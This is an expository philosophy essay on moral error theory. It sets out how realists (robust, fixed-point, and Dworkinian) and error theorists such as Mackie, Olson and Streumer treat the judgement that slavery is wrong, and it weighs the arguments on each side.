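# Moral Error Theory and the Certainty That Slavery Is Wrong

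## What people commit themselves to when they say slavery is wrong

Moral error theory is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. According to the theory, people who make moral judgements are trying to state moral facts, but there are no such facts, so none of their judgements is true. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie named the theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). If the theory is correct, it is not true that breaking promises is wrong, or that slavery is wrong.

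In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes critics who answer every kind of doubt about morality with a question: don't you know that slavery is morally wrong? Most people would say they do, and that they are surer of it than of any argument a philosopher might offer against it. Sinnott-Armstrong suspects that the ease of this reply is a sign of misunderstanding on both sides. Some of the misunderstanding is about error theory, and some is about how much people commit themselves to when they say that slavery is wrong.

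### Judging slavery and theorising about the judgement

"Slavery is wrong" is a first-order moral judgement, meaning a judgement about what is right or wrong. "Slavery is permissible" and "the descendants of slaves are owed compensation" are also first-order judgements. A metaethical theory is about what such judgements mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. People can agree at one level and disagree at the other, just as two mathematicians can agree that seven is prime and disagree about whether numbers exist.

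Mackie thought that people's moral views and their views about the status of morality were completely independent. In a passage reprinted in LibreTexts' *JL Mackie*, he imagines a man who holds strong and thoroughly conventional moral views but believes that they are only attitudes and policies that he and other people hold. He also imagines a man who rejects all established morality because he believes it is an objective truth that it is evil. The first man condemns slavery along with his neighbours even though he is a sceptic in metaethics, while the second might condemn almost nothing that his neighbours condemn.

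### The five claims

Someone who is sure that slavery is wrong usually accepts more than the bare judgement. Five claims tend to come with it:

1. *Truth*: it is true that slavery is wrong.
2. *Reach*: slavery was wrong even of the slaveholders who approved of it.
3. *Independence*: slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.
4. *Conflict*: whoever says that slavery is permissible contradicts us and is mistaken.
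5. *Certainty*: we are surer that slavery is wrong than we are of most philosophical premises.

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1996) drew up a similar list for genocide in *Objectivity and Truth* and called it the "face value view". He wrote that most people think that genocide is wrong, that this opinion is true and perhaps known to be true, that those who disagree are making a bad mistake, and that the matter is objective.

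Enoch's *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* contains tests for three of the claims, which readers can try on themselves. The test for reach starts from a joke. A child is glad that he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach, for the child, is that he dislikes it. But nobody laughs at someone who is glad to have grown up in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. He still counts slavery as wrong when he imagines a life in which he approved of it, and that seems perfectly sensible.

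On conflict, Enoch asks what a moral disagreement feels like. Arguing about whether dark chocolate is better than milk chocolate feels like exchanging preferences, while arguing about whether humans are warming the climate feels like trying to get something right. Enoch finds that moral arguments feel like the climate argument and predicts that his readers will agree. On independence, he asks what would be true if people's practices or beliefs were different. Top hats would be in fashion if everyone wore them, but smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women would be just as wrong in a society where everyone accepted it, and most people would presumably say the same about slavery.

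Of these claims, reach and independence are the easiest to confuse. Reach concerns actual slaveholders, who lived among people, above all the enslaved, who did not share their approval of slavery. Independence concerns an imagined world in which nobody disapproves of it. Suppose someone thinks that an act is wrong if most human beings recoil from it. That person can say that a slaveholder did wrong even if he approved of what he did, provided that most people recoil from it. But Dworkin points out that on such a view even genocide would cease to be wicked if most people stopped recoiling from it. Someone who holds this view about slavery therefore keeps truth and reach but gives up independence.

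A person can also accept independence without reach. In Dworkin's example, someone might think that abortion is wrong because of what it is, whatever anyone feels about it, but not wrong in communities whose religious life supports a different conception of the sacredness of life. A parallel view of slavery is unattractive but consistent. It holds that slavery is wrong in societies like ours, and would be wrong here even if we all came to approve of it, but was not wrong in some ancient societies because their institutions were so different.

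If "slavery is wrong" means roughly "slavery is against the standards I accept", an abolitionist who says it and a slaveholder who denies it can both speak truly, and neither contradicts the other. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer held that someone who calls stealing wrong expresses a special disapproval of it and doesn't say anything true or false. On his view, two people who express opposite feelings about slavery do clash, but neither has made a mistake about a moral fact.

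The claim of certainty is about people's confidence, and people have been confident of falsehoods. An error theorist can accept it as a report of how sure people are, and can feel as inclined as anyone to judge that slavery is wrong. Someone who accepts the other four claims can reject this one if he thinks a good enough philosophical argument ought to shake his confidence.

Dworkin argued that independence, the claim that slavery would be wrong even if nobody thought so, is itself a first-order moral claim. Someone who asserts it is condemning slavery in a society that approves of it, and someone who denies it, he thought, finds nothing morally objectionable there. Blackburn (1996), who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes, agreed in a reply to Dworkin's essay, and complained that he himself had been making the same point since 1980. He added that "slavery is bad" and "it is true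 that slavery is bad" mean the same thing. If Dworkin and Blackburn are right, a person can affirm truth and independence as part of ordinary moralising, without deciding which metaethical theory is correct. Mackie's clean division between first-order morality and metaethics also looks less secure, since some sentences that he would have counted as metaethics turn out to have a moral reading.

### Three questions that sort the theories

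Geoff Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), sorts theories by two questions: whether people who make moral claims purport to report facts, and whether some of those claims are true. Philosophers who answer yes to the first question are cognitivists. They think that moral judgements are truth-apt, which means that they can be true or false, as "the cat is black" can and a command like "shut the door" cannot. A truth-apt claim can still be false, as "There are witches in this village" is.

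In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce, himself an error theorist, raises the further question of whether the truth of moral judgements, if any are true, depends on what people think or feel. He gives the example of a diamond worth $1,000, which would still be carbon if we all believed otherwise, but would be worth less if everyone thought it was.

Four positions come out of the answers.

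- Moral realists hold that people who condemn slavery are stating a fact, and that nobody's attitudes make it a fact. (Sayre-McCord also counts as realists some philosophers who leave the question about attitudes open, but the narrower use is the traditional one.)
- Error theorists agree that people who condemn slavery are trying to state a fact, and hold that there is no such fact for them to state. The question about attitudes then has nothing to apply to.
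- Expressivists hold that to condemn slavery is, at bottom, to express an attitude or a plan. Those among them who call themselves quasi-realists, Blackburn included, try to earn the right to speak of moral truth, knowledge and mistake all the same.
- Moral relativists hold that "slavery is wrong" is true or false only relative to a moral framework, the set of moral standards that a person or society accepts, and that no framework is uniquely correct.

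Asking whether it is true that slavery is wrong does not cleanly separate realists, expressivists and error theorists. If "it is true that slavery is wrong" only repeats "slavery is wrong", then anyone who condemns slavery can call the condemnation true, including expressivists, who can do so without changing their view. Sayre-McCord notes that expressivists then need some other way to say how they differ from realists. Error theorists also face a difficulty, because they condemn slavery as readily as anyone, and on this reading of "true" it is hard for them to keep denying that the condemnation is true.

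Relativism does not fit neatly under the question about attitudes either. Joyce imagines someone who believes that different castes have different duties and who, when asked why, says that is just how the universe is. That person thinks moral truth is relative to a group but does not think it depends on anyone's attitudes. The relativists listed above do bring in attitudes, since a framework is something people accept.

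### What error theorists do not hold

Error theorists deny that it is true that slavery is wrong, which sounds like a defence of slavery, but they also deny the slaveholder's moral claims. On their view, it is not true that slavery is permissible or that an owner has a moral right to his property. Sinnott-Armstrong uses the example of eating meat to explain how little an error theorist can mean by "not wrong". An error theorist can say that eating meat is not wrong if he means only that "eating meat is wrong" is not true. He cannot add that people ought to be free to eat it, because that would be a moral claim.

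Joyce (2001) makes a related point in *The Myth of Morality* with the Polynesian idea of *tapu*, a kind of pollution that passes from objects to people by contact and that ritual washing can remove. A European explorer who decides that nothing is really *tapu* does not thereby imply anything about how tolerant he will be of the islanders' way of talking, or recommend the acts they avoid.

Dworkin doubted that anyone can stay neutral in this way. Someone who tells both sides of an argument about abortion that there are no moral properties implies that they are wrong to argue on moral grounds. Dworkin held that this has the same consequences for action as saying that abortion is permissible. He is right that the theory rules out moral grounds, so an error theorist who campaigns against slavery cannot consistently give its wrongness as his reason. But the error theorist can still hate what slavery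 does to people and want it stopped, and his theory does not imply that he should leave slaveholders alone.

People also confuse error theory with doubt about whether anyone can know moral truths. Both views are called moral scepticism, and Mackie used the name "moral skepticism" for his own. Nelson (1998), in *Moral scepticism*, distinguishes sceptics who think we cannot get the evidence to justify moral judgements from more radical sceptics who think there are no moral truths to know. A sceptic about moral knowledge can think of right and wrong as we think of the number of people enslaved in the city of Rome on a given day in 50 BC, which is a fact even though nobody will ever know it. Such a person may even firmly believe that slavery is wrong and that an independent moral reality makes it so, and deny only that anyone has adequate grounds for the belief. If no moral judgement is true,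 nobody has moral knowledge, because nobody can know what isn't true. But some moral judgements could be true even if nobody had moral knowledge.

Error theory is also confused with the view that morality varies by culture. Realists, relativists and error theorists can all accept that cultures have held different moral opinions. Relativists add that the abolitionist's judgement is true by one framework and the slaveholder's by another, while error theorists hold that neither judgement is true. Error theorists can report that slavery was acceptable *to* a certain society, just as Joyce's explorer can report that the islanders consider something *tapu*, but this is a statement about what people believed.

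Scholars dispute whether Mackie himself held that all moral statements are untrue. Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, observes that Mackie's book opens by stating that there are no objective values, and that Mackie never endorses without qualification the claim that all moral statements are untrue. The theory now known by Mackie's term, "error theory", does include that claim, which is the part that conflicts with the certainty that slavery is wrong.

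### What certainty would have to show

Error theorists deny that it is true that slavery is wrong, which is the part of the judgement people are surest of. Some philosophers think this certainty refutes error theory. They give what is known as a Moorean argument, that the judgement is more credible than any premise the error theorist can offer against it. Enoch's tests show what kind of truth people are claiming, and error theorists already agree that people claim it. The tests cannot settle whether the claim is true, since Enoch himself says that many religious beliefs would pass them and that atheism might still be correct. The dispute is over whether being so sure of a moral judgement is a good reason to think it true.

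Being certain that slavery is wrong is not enough to count against relativism, because a relativist can agree that it is true, by our framework, that slavery is wrong. The case against relativism has to rest on reach, independence and conflict, and people may be less sure of these than they are that slavery is wrong. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Joyce doubts that common sense includes any firm view on whether morality is objective. Enoch expects that nearly everyone who tries his tests will find that they already think it is.

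## Realism: slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks

Moral realists more or less accept all five claims, but they disagree about what makes it true that slavery is wrong. Robust realists believe in moral facts beyond the facts that scientists study. Others have argued that some moral judgements are true because of what the concept of wrongness is, roughly as it is true that bachelors are unmarried. Dworkin counted independence as a moral claim and thought that moral argument was all the support realism needed.

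### Robust realism

In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch describes robust realism as the view that there are "perfectly objective, irreducibly normative" moral truths. A truth is normative if it concerns what people ought to do, or what counts for or against doing it. It is irreducibly normative if nobody could restate it as a truth about pain, preferences or social rules. A complete record of a sugar plantation would include every whipping, every sale of a child, the owner's profits, and what everyone there thought and felt. Robust realists think this record would still omit the fact that all this was wrong. They also think this fact does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

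Enoch adds that the view concerns some moral truths, not necessarily all. A robust realist could therefore think that the wrongness of slavery depends on attitudes, though it would be odd to believe in objective moral truths and not include this one. Shafer-Landau defended a similar realism in *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003) and, with John Bengson and Terence Cuneo, in *The Moral Universe* (2024).

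Facts of this kind need a lot of explaining. Schechter's *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism* lists questions about them, including how they fit into a scientific picture of the world, how they are tied to ordinary facts, and how our words and thoughts can be about them. Mackie thought such facts were too strange to believe in.

Robust realism makes the tie between wrongness and ordinary facts hard to explain. Suppose that two plantations are exactly alike, including every blow and every thought. Nearly everyone agrees that slavery could not be wrong on one and acceptable on the other. (Philosophers say that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral.) If wrongness were simply a kind of suffering, there would be nothing to explain. But robust realists say that it is a further property, so it is fair to ask why the two plantations can never differ in it. Tristram McPherson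 thinks that robust realists have to treat this connection as a necessity with no explanation, which he counts heavily against their view, though not as a refutation. *The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau 2014) discusses his argument at length.

Robust realists also have to explain how anyone could know such facts. If wrongness has no effects, the wrongness of slavery did not cause anyone to believe that slavery is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau set out an evolutionary form of this worry. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that were useful to our ancestors, whether or not they were true. Our concepts alone also allow the true morality to be almost anything. Sharon Street, who presses the objection, says that, as far as our concepts go, survival might be bad and our children's lives worthless. If moral truth is also independent of what we think, evolution could have led us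 to it only by a remarkable coincidence.

For thousands of years most people did not believe that slavery was wrong, so evolution does not obviously explain why we believe it now. But a critic of realism can explain the belief by upbringing and culture instead, and ask why these should have led us to an independent moral truth when they led so many earlier societies away from it.

### The moral fixed points

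Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer both worries by denying that morality might have been almost anything. They think that some moral judgements with real content are conceptual truths, which they call the moral fixed points. They give ten examples and say that the list is incomplete. In slightly simplified form, five of them are:

- Killing people for recreation is wrong.
- Humiliating others simply for pleasure is wrong.
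- Torturing others just because they have inconvenienced you is wrong.
- Imposing severe burdens on others simply because of their physical appearance is wrong.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is easy and costs very little.

"Wrong" here means *pro tanto* wrong. That an act is torture always counts against it, but other considerations might in principle outweigh this. The fixed points also hold only for beings who, like us, are mortal, feel pain, can reason and make friends, and have some sympathy for one another, and only in worlds with laws of nature close to ours. In a world where people regenerated shortly after being killed, killing them might not be even *pro tanto* wrong.

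Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use "concept" to mean a way of thinking about something, which many people can share and which exists whether or not anyone uses it. They think it is part of the nature of the concept of wrongness that whatever falls under "recreational slaughter" also falls under "wrong". Conceptual truths like this need not be obvious. For example, it is plausibly a conceptual truth that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, but this was far from obvious to philosophers before 1963.

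They offer four signs that a judgement is a conceptual truth, and they think the fixed points show all four. Such a judgement is necessarily true if it is true. It helps to fix what the subject is, so someone who rejects it seems to be talking about something else. Denying it bewilders people who understand it. People can know it just by understanding the concepts in it.

If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, robust realists have much less to explain. The connection between wrongness and acts such as recreational slaughter is no longer unexplained, because it follows from the concept of wrongness. Evolution and culture could not have given us a morality without the fixed points, because a code without them would not be a morality. People can know the fixed points without any causal contact with moral facts, just as they know that whatever is actual is possible. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau leave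 open the question of why anybody should follow morality rather than a rival code that lacks the fixed points, on the ground that every moral realist faces it.

### Whether error theorists are conceptually deficient

Error theorists deny that anything is wrong, so they deny the fixed points too, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau conclude that they are "conceptually deficient". Someone can be deficient in this sense by lacking the concept of wrongness or by having a poor grasp of it. He can also have a confused grasp of it, for instance if he thinks that it does not cover what people do to an "out group" such as those they have conquered in battle. Error theorists are deficient in another way, because they understand the concept but do not acknowledge what plainly follows from it. They may be brilliant and kind, and the murder of a child may seem as wrong to them as to anyone, but unsound arguments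 have persuaded them that it is not. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also criticize them for giving up something highly evident for the sake of something highly contentious, such as the claim that all of a person's reasons for action depend on what he wants.

Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, accepts that if the fixed points were conceptual truths, error theorists would be conceptually deficient. But there is no good reason to think error theorists are deficient, Ingram argues, so we can deny that the fixed points are conceptual truths. Error theorists do not lack or misunderstand the concept of wrongness, because they agree with robust realists about what moral judgements mean and disagree only about what exists.

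Error theorists also use an ordinary method. They start with the same intuitions everyone has, look for a theory that would vindicate them, try to repair it when it runs into trouble, and give up the intuitions only when the repairs fail. Philosophers have argued this way against free will and the reality of time. Ingram is sympathetic to the kind of realism that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau want to defend, which makes his resistance to their argument more telling.

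Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, tried to save the charge of conceptual deficiency by revising it. He argues that error theorists see intuitively that torturing children for fun is wrong, so their moral concepts are in order, but that when they theorise they fail to recognise that they have grasped a conceptual truth. Kyriacou calls this "meta-conceptual" deficiency and suggests that it comes from an intellectual vice, a narrow-minded attachment to a naturalism on which positing few kinds of things matters more than making sense of moral experience. He also complains that Ingram had offered no other explanation of the four signs.

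In a second reply, Ingram argued in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?* (2018) that the charge does not fit its targets. Someone could find moral facts too strange to believe in and yet think that conscious experience lies outside the natural world. That person would be an error theorist without any general devotion to naturalism, so such devotion cannot be what makes people error theorists. One could narrow the charge to fit every error theorist, but it would then be only a charge of dogmatism about error theory. We would expect such dogmatists to defend their theory when someone attacks it, but fair-minded philosophers do that too.

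Ingram has the better argument here, but it does not settle much. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use "deficient" so broadly that it covers a careful, unprejudiced person who overlooked a conceptual truth. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, error theorists are deficient in this sense, whatever their character. We still need to know whether the fixed points are conceptual truths.

Evers and Streumer (2016) argue in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* that the moral fixed points are not conceptual truths. A Christian might think that a faith must include the belief that God rewards benevolence to count as Christianity. But it is not a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because it is not a conceptual truth that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that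 if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong. Error theorists can accept this, and also that if anything is wrong, slavery is. They can also explain the four signs. For example, denying that recreational slaughter is wrong may bewilder people because error theory is emotionally hard to accept.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that God's existence requires something of the world, whereas wrongness requires only that people do things like slaughtering each other for fun. Evers and Streumer think this reply would force them to give up their realism. They imagine an "anti-moralist" with a rival concept, wrong-anti, that guides his conduct and blame as "wrong" guides ours. For him it is a conceptual truth that *stopping* recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. We could equally imagine slaveholders whose concept guarantees that helping a slave to escape is wrong-anti. An ordinary robust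 realist can say that some acts really are wrong and that nothing is really wrong-anti. But if wrongness requires only a concept and acts that fit it, the slaveholders' concept is as legitimate as ours. This objection is more serious than Ingram's because it does not depend on anything about error theorists.

### Whether slavery would be a fixed point

Slavery is not on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list. The nearest item is about burdening people because of their physical appearance, which would cover owners who enslaved people only because of the colour of their skin. But slaveholders have often given other grounds, such as capture in war, debt or birth to an enslaved mother, and many just wanted the labour.

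"Slavery is wrong" shows some of the signs of a conceptual truth. If it is true, it is presumably necessarily true for beings like us, and people today are bewildered when someone denies it. But Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also say that the fixed points have been endorsed almost universally across times and cultures, and the claim that slavery is wrong has not been. It is also implausible that everyone who accepted slavery was talking about something other than morality.

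One could say that those people had a confused grasp of wrongness that left out the conquered. This is consistent with the theory, but it weakens part of the case for the fixed points, which is that competent people everywhere accept them. The more dissenters we set aside as incompetent, the less evidence the agreement of the rest provides.

Deriving the wrongness of slavery from the fixed points looks more promising. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think we may be able to infer further moral truths from them. They also suggest that another conceptual truth may be that it is wrong to impose agony on others solely for personal gain, and a great deal of slavery did that. But the conclusion would also be *pro tanto*. It would mean only that something counts against slavery, which even a slaveholder who called it a necessary evil could accept. People today are certain that nothing outweighed the wrong.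 That requires a judgement about how much the wrong weighs, which the fixed points do not supply.

### Realism as a moral doctrine

Dworkin saw no need for special moral facts or theories of concepts. He argued against philosophers who claim to judge morality from outside it. He called them "archimedean", after Archimedes, who wanted a place to stand from which he could move the earth. An archimedean may agree that slavery is wrong and deny only that it is *really* wrong, or that its wrongness is "out there".

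Dworkin asked what "really" adds to the claim that slavery is really wrong. He drew a comparison with Richard Rorty, who granted that mountains exist and would exist without people, but denied that they are part of "Reality as It Is In Itself". Dworkin argued that Rorty was either denying what he had just granted, if the capitalised phrase has its ordinary sense, or denying something that nobody believed, if it has a special one. He thought that "really wrong" raises the same problem. In ordinary speech, someone who says that slavery is really wrong means that it is wrong whatever people feel about it, and that is a moral opinion.

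To know whether slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, we should ask what makes it wrong. Suppose it is wrong because it puts people wholly under an owner's power and allows him to sell their children. Slavery would still do both if everyone approved of it. Anyone who thinks approval would make slavery permissible has to explain why approval matters so much, and that explanation would also be moral reasoning.

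The legal philosopher Kramer (2017), in *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, holds a similar view, which he calls moral realism as a moral doctrine. He thinks that questions about the status of morality are themselves moral questions, usually very abstract ones, and that morality is objective in several senses, including independence of what anyone thinks. He defends its objectivity entirely on moral grounds. (He also thinks that Blackburn's quasi-realism is the same doctrine under another name.)

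If Dworkin and Kramer are right, a metaethical theory that takes a position on whether morality is independent of what anyone thinks is not morally neutral. Kramer also discusses Dworkin's charge that error theory is not neutral, because an error theorist who denies that slavery is forbidden seems committed to judging that it is permissible.

Error theorists usually answer that they deny permissibility as well, and Kramer asks what entitles them to. Mackie objected to facts that would by their nature require or forbid conduct. To call an act permissible is only to say that no moral requirement forbids it, so Mackie's objection does not apply to permissibility. An error theorist might say that human conduct is like Jupiter's orbit around the sun, which is neither permissible nor impermissible because moral categories do not apply to it. Kramer thinks nothing in the arguments for error theory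 supports such a drastic claim. Even if it were true, he adds, error theorists would still have to say that members of the Ku Klux Klan have no moral obligation to refrain from lynching.

Jonas Olson, an error theorist whom Kramer discusses, has a reply to the first part of this. Listeners normally take "not wrong" to mean "permissible", because people who call an act "not wrong" are normally applying some set of moral rules. But on Olson's view, listeners infer from the conversation that the act is permissible, and the words themselves do not entail it.

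An error theorist does not leave everyone's moral opinions as they were, but his reasons may still be free of moral assumptions. Dworkin himself distinguished the two, saying that a sceptic could take sides in moral disputes and still argue from wholly non-moral premises. If Kramer's argument works, it shows that error theory has moral consequences, but not that only a moral argument could establish or refute the theory.

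Realists also have to justify the claim that slavery would be wrong even if nobody thought so. In the same set of replies to Dworkin as Blackburn's, Michael Otsuka described a "modest skeptic" who agrees that slavery is wrong but denies this further claim. He compared the skeptic's opponents to Victorians who might have been convinced that eating with one's fingers would be gauche even if nobody found it gauche. That conviction would have fitted their other views about manners, and no science of their day would have contradicted it. Otsuka thinks it would still have been unjustified, because being gauche is only a matter of going against a culture's practices.

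A Victorian could have borrowed Dworkin's defence and insisted that whether table manners bind us whatever anyone thinks is a question within etiquette. So Dworkin needs to show not only that the independence of morality is a moral claim, but also that there is a good moral argument for it. Here slavery does seem to differ from table manners. If everyone ate with their fingers and nobody minded, it is hard to say what would still be wrong with it, but enslaved people would be just as much in their owners' power even if everyone approved of slavery.

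### Whether the dispute is about standing firm

In *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*, Melis Erdur agrees that the debate is a moral one, but thinks this counts against realists as well as relativists. As Erdur describes it, realists argue that slavery was wrong even during the thousands of years when most people accepted it. Relativists point to people who practised slavery and racism believing that objective truth was on their side, and conclude that we should treat our own convictions as merely what we think.

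Erdur thinks that neither side has any metaphysical evidence and that they are arguing about whether people should stand firm in their strongest moral convictions. Both sides take it for granted that slavery is wrong, so neither argument could give anyone a reason to doubt it. Erdur advises people to stand firm in the conviction that slavery is wrong without a theory of where morality comes from.

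Erdur (2016), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, had earlier accused realists of a moral mistake. Erdur starts with the thought that if right and wrong depended on our opinions, slavery would have been right had we approved of it. Many philosophers posit an independent moral reality to avoid this result. As Blanchard (2019) reconstructs the objection in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, a realist who is repeatedly asked why genocide is wrong will eventually answer that an independent reality makes it so. Erdur holds that genocide is wrong because of the pain and loss, whether or not any independent reality confirms it, and would stop at that answer because the case is strongest there.

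Blanchard objects that the word "why" changes its meaning during the argument. Newton can explain why a body stays at rest by citing the law of inertia. If someone asks why the law makes a difference and he replies that an independent reality dictates it, he has added nothing to the physics. He has answered a different question, whether laws of nature are real or only useful constructs. A realist can likewise say that slavery is wrong because of what it does to people. If someone then asks what sort of fact that is, the realist can answer that it holds independently of us, and this answer does not compete with the first.

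Blanchard's distinction answers the charge that realism treats metaphysics, rather than the victims, as the reason slavery is wrong. But part of Erdur's complaint is still useful as advice to realists. Some realists, including Enoch, think realism helps justify standing one's ground in a moral dispute. It would be a moral mistake for a realist to resolve to stop standing his ground against slavery if his metaphysics turned out to be false. Blanchard is willing to grant this, but replies that realism doesn't require anyone to make that resolution.

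Golub (2021) argues in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?* that the objection cannot work against realists who, like Dworkin, treat realism as part of morality, and that robust realists may well have good answers too.

### How the three versions treat the five claims

All three kinds of realist can affirm truth, reach and independence, but they explain these claims differently. They differ more over conflict and certainty.

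| Claim | Robust realism | Moral fixed points | Realism as a moral doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | There is an objective moral fact that slavery is wrong. | The concept of wrongness makes it true, if slavery is a fixed point. If it only follows from fixed points, it is true *pro tanto*. | It is true, and the reasons for thinking so are moral reasons. |
| Reach | The fact holds for slaveholders whatever they believed. | The concept applies to what slaveholders did, even if they had a confused grasp of it. | Slaveholders did wrong, and to say so is to judge them morally. |
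| Independence | This is a claim about what kind of fact wrongness is. | The truth comes from the concept, for beings like us in worlds like ours, and not from anyone's approval. | This is a further moral claim, which needs a moral argument. |
| Conflict | Whoever calls slavery permissible is mistaken about a fact. | He is mistaken about what falls under "wrong", unless he uses the word for some other concept, in which case he does not contradict us. | He is morally mistaken. |
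| Certainty | It is justified only if we have some reliable way of knowing moral facts. | Understanding the concept is enough for knowledge of the fixed points, but slavery may not be one. | It is justified if the belief survives moral reflection. |

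## Error theory: it is not true that slavery is wrong

Error theorists agree with robust realists that slavery could be wrong only if there were an irreducibly normative fact that it is wrong. Such a fact would give slaveholders a reason to stop, regardless of what they wanted. But error theorists think there is no such fact, so a complete record of a plantation would not include one.

Error theorists usually reach this view by arguing from what they think all moral judgements have in common, rather than from doubts about slavery in particular.

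### Mackie's arguments from relativity and queerness

Mackie's argument from relativity starts from how much moral codes have varied between societies and periods. He wrote, in a sentence reprinted in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, that this variation is easier to explain if the codes "reflect ways of life" than if they express perceptions of objective values, most of them badly distorted. Joyce retells Mackie's example of monogamy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*. It is hard to believe that one society had access to the moral facts about marriage and another did not. More probably, monogamy became the custom in one place for local reasons, and people there came to approve of what they were already doing.

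The University of Southampton's *Moral Objectivity* uses slavery to introduce the argument. Many societies have accepted forms of slavery that most people now find abhorrent. If Mackie is right, people came to approve of slavery because they lived off slave labour, or to condemn it because they did not, and neither group was perceiving a moral fact.

Some realists reply that the disagreement is less fundamental than it looks. A slaveholder and his critic may both have thought that nobody should harm the innocent without good reason, but disagreed about what the enslaved were like or what would happen if they were freed. Mackie answered that people mostly make moral judgements by responding immediately to something about an act, rather than by applying principles, and that other people respond to the same thing quite differently.

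Other realists accept that the disagreement is deep but attribute it to how much money slaveholders had at stake. People who stand to lose by noticing a fact often fail to notice it. Tobacco companies denied that smoking causes cancer, and nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about whether it does. Slavery is therefore a worse example for Mackie than monogamy, because neither society in the monogamy case has such an obvious motive for getting the answer wrong.

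Error theorists have relied more on Mackie's argument from queerness, which concerns categorical imperatives. These are instructions that apply to people whatever their ends. "Go to bed now" is usually advice to someone who wants a good night's sleep. We withdraw it if he doesn't want one, but we don't withdraw "don't enslave people" when a planter says he needs the labour.

Mackie did not object to all categorical imperatives. A chess player must not move a rook diagonally, however much he wants to, and Mackie found nothing mysterious in this. Chess is an institution that people created and maintain, and its rules apply to a player only in the sense that they are part of that institution. Mackie thought that people who make moral judgements claim something more, that there are requirements "which simply are there, in the nature of things". A requirement of this kind against slavery would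 give a slaveholder a reason to free the people he owns, even if he did not want to and no society had ever adopted a rule against slavery. Mackie thought that such a requirement would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need an equally strange faculty to detect it.

Harvard University's lecture handout *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) quotes Mackie's two descriptions of such requirements. In the first, from Plato, anyone who knows that something is good is thereby moved to pursue it. In the second, from the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke, a situation has a demand for a certain action "somehow built into it". Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery but went on owning slaves, so knowing that something is wrong does not seem to guarantee that a person will stop doing it. If Mackie had meant that moral judgements imply such a guarantee,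 he would have been attacking something that few people believe. Joyce prefers the reading on which wrongness demands that people stop, whether or not the demand moves them.

The handout compares Mackie's reasoning with the case against phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was stored in everything flammable and released by burning. Phlogiston would have to be such a substance, but no such substance exists, so there is no phlogiston. Mackie likewise argues that moral values would have to be objectively prescriptive, but nothing is, so there are no moral values.

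### Olson's and Streumer's arguments

"Queer" is a vague word, and later error theorists have tried to say exactly what is wrong with moral facts. In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Jonas Olson separates four complaints that Mackie ran together. They concern how moral facts depend on other facts, how we could know them, how they could motivate us, and their irreducible normativity. Olson thinks that only the last has much force. His argument from it runs roughly as follows:

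1. If there are moral facts, then some facts favour certain courses of action, and this favouring is irreducibly normative.
2. Irreducibly normative favouring is queer.
3. So if there are moral facts, they involve something queer, and are queer themselves.
4. We have good reason to think that nothing so queer exists.
5. So there are no moral facts.

Suppose that selling a woman will separate her from her children. Most of us think this fact counts against selling her. Olson rejects the idea that it does so regardless of local custom or what her owner would regret. There would be nothing strange about the claim if it meant only that custom forbids the sale or that the owner would regret it.

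Many philosophers find nothing queer in this idea. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Error Theory*, Olson accepts that the two sides reach a stalemate here. He tries to break it by appealing to theoretical economy and explaining why people would believe in moral facts even if there were none. The argument then depends less on whether moral facts are queer than on whether we need them for anything. Olson thinks that if we don't need slavery's wrongness to explain why people condemn it, we should leave wrongness out of our account of the world. Enoch has argued that we need normative truths to deliberate about what to do, which would be a reason to believe in them even if they explained nothing.

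Bart Streumer's argument in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) does not rely on strangeness at all. It covers every normative property, including being a reason to believe something:

1. If there are normative properties, they are identical to descriptive properties.
2. No normative property is identical to a descriptive property.
3. So there are no normative properties.

A descriptive property is one we can ascribe without implying anything about what people ought to do or believe, such as being painful or profitable. The argument for the first premise starts from the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral, as in the case of the two identical plantations. If we described every possible wrong act completely in non-moral terms and joined the descriptions with "or", the result would be an enormous description that necessarily fits all wrong acts and nothing else. Streumer holds that if two descriptions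 necessarily fit exactly the same things, they pick out the same property. So if wrongness exists, it is the property that the enormous description picks out.

To defend the second premise, Streumer asks what could make "wrong" pick out one descriptive property rather than another. If this depended on how people would use the word under certain conditions, such as being fully informed and consistent, then people in those conditions could never be mistaken about what is wrong. But it seems that they could be, since a fully informed and consistent society of slaveholders might still be mistaken about slavery. If some further normative fact settles what "wrong" picks out, we can ask the same question about that fact.

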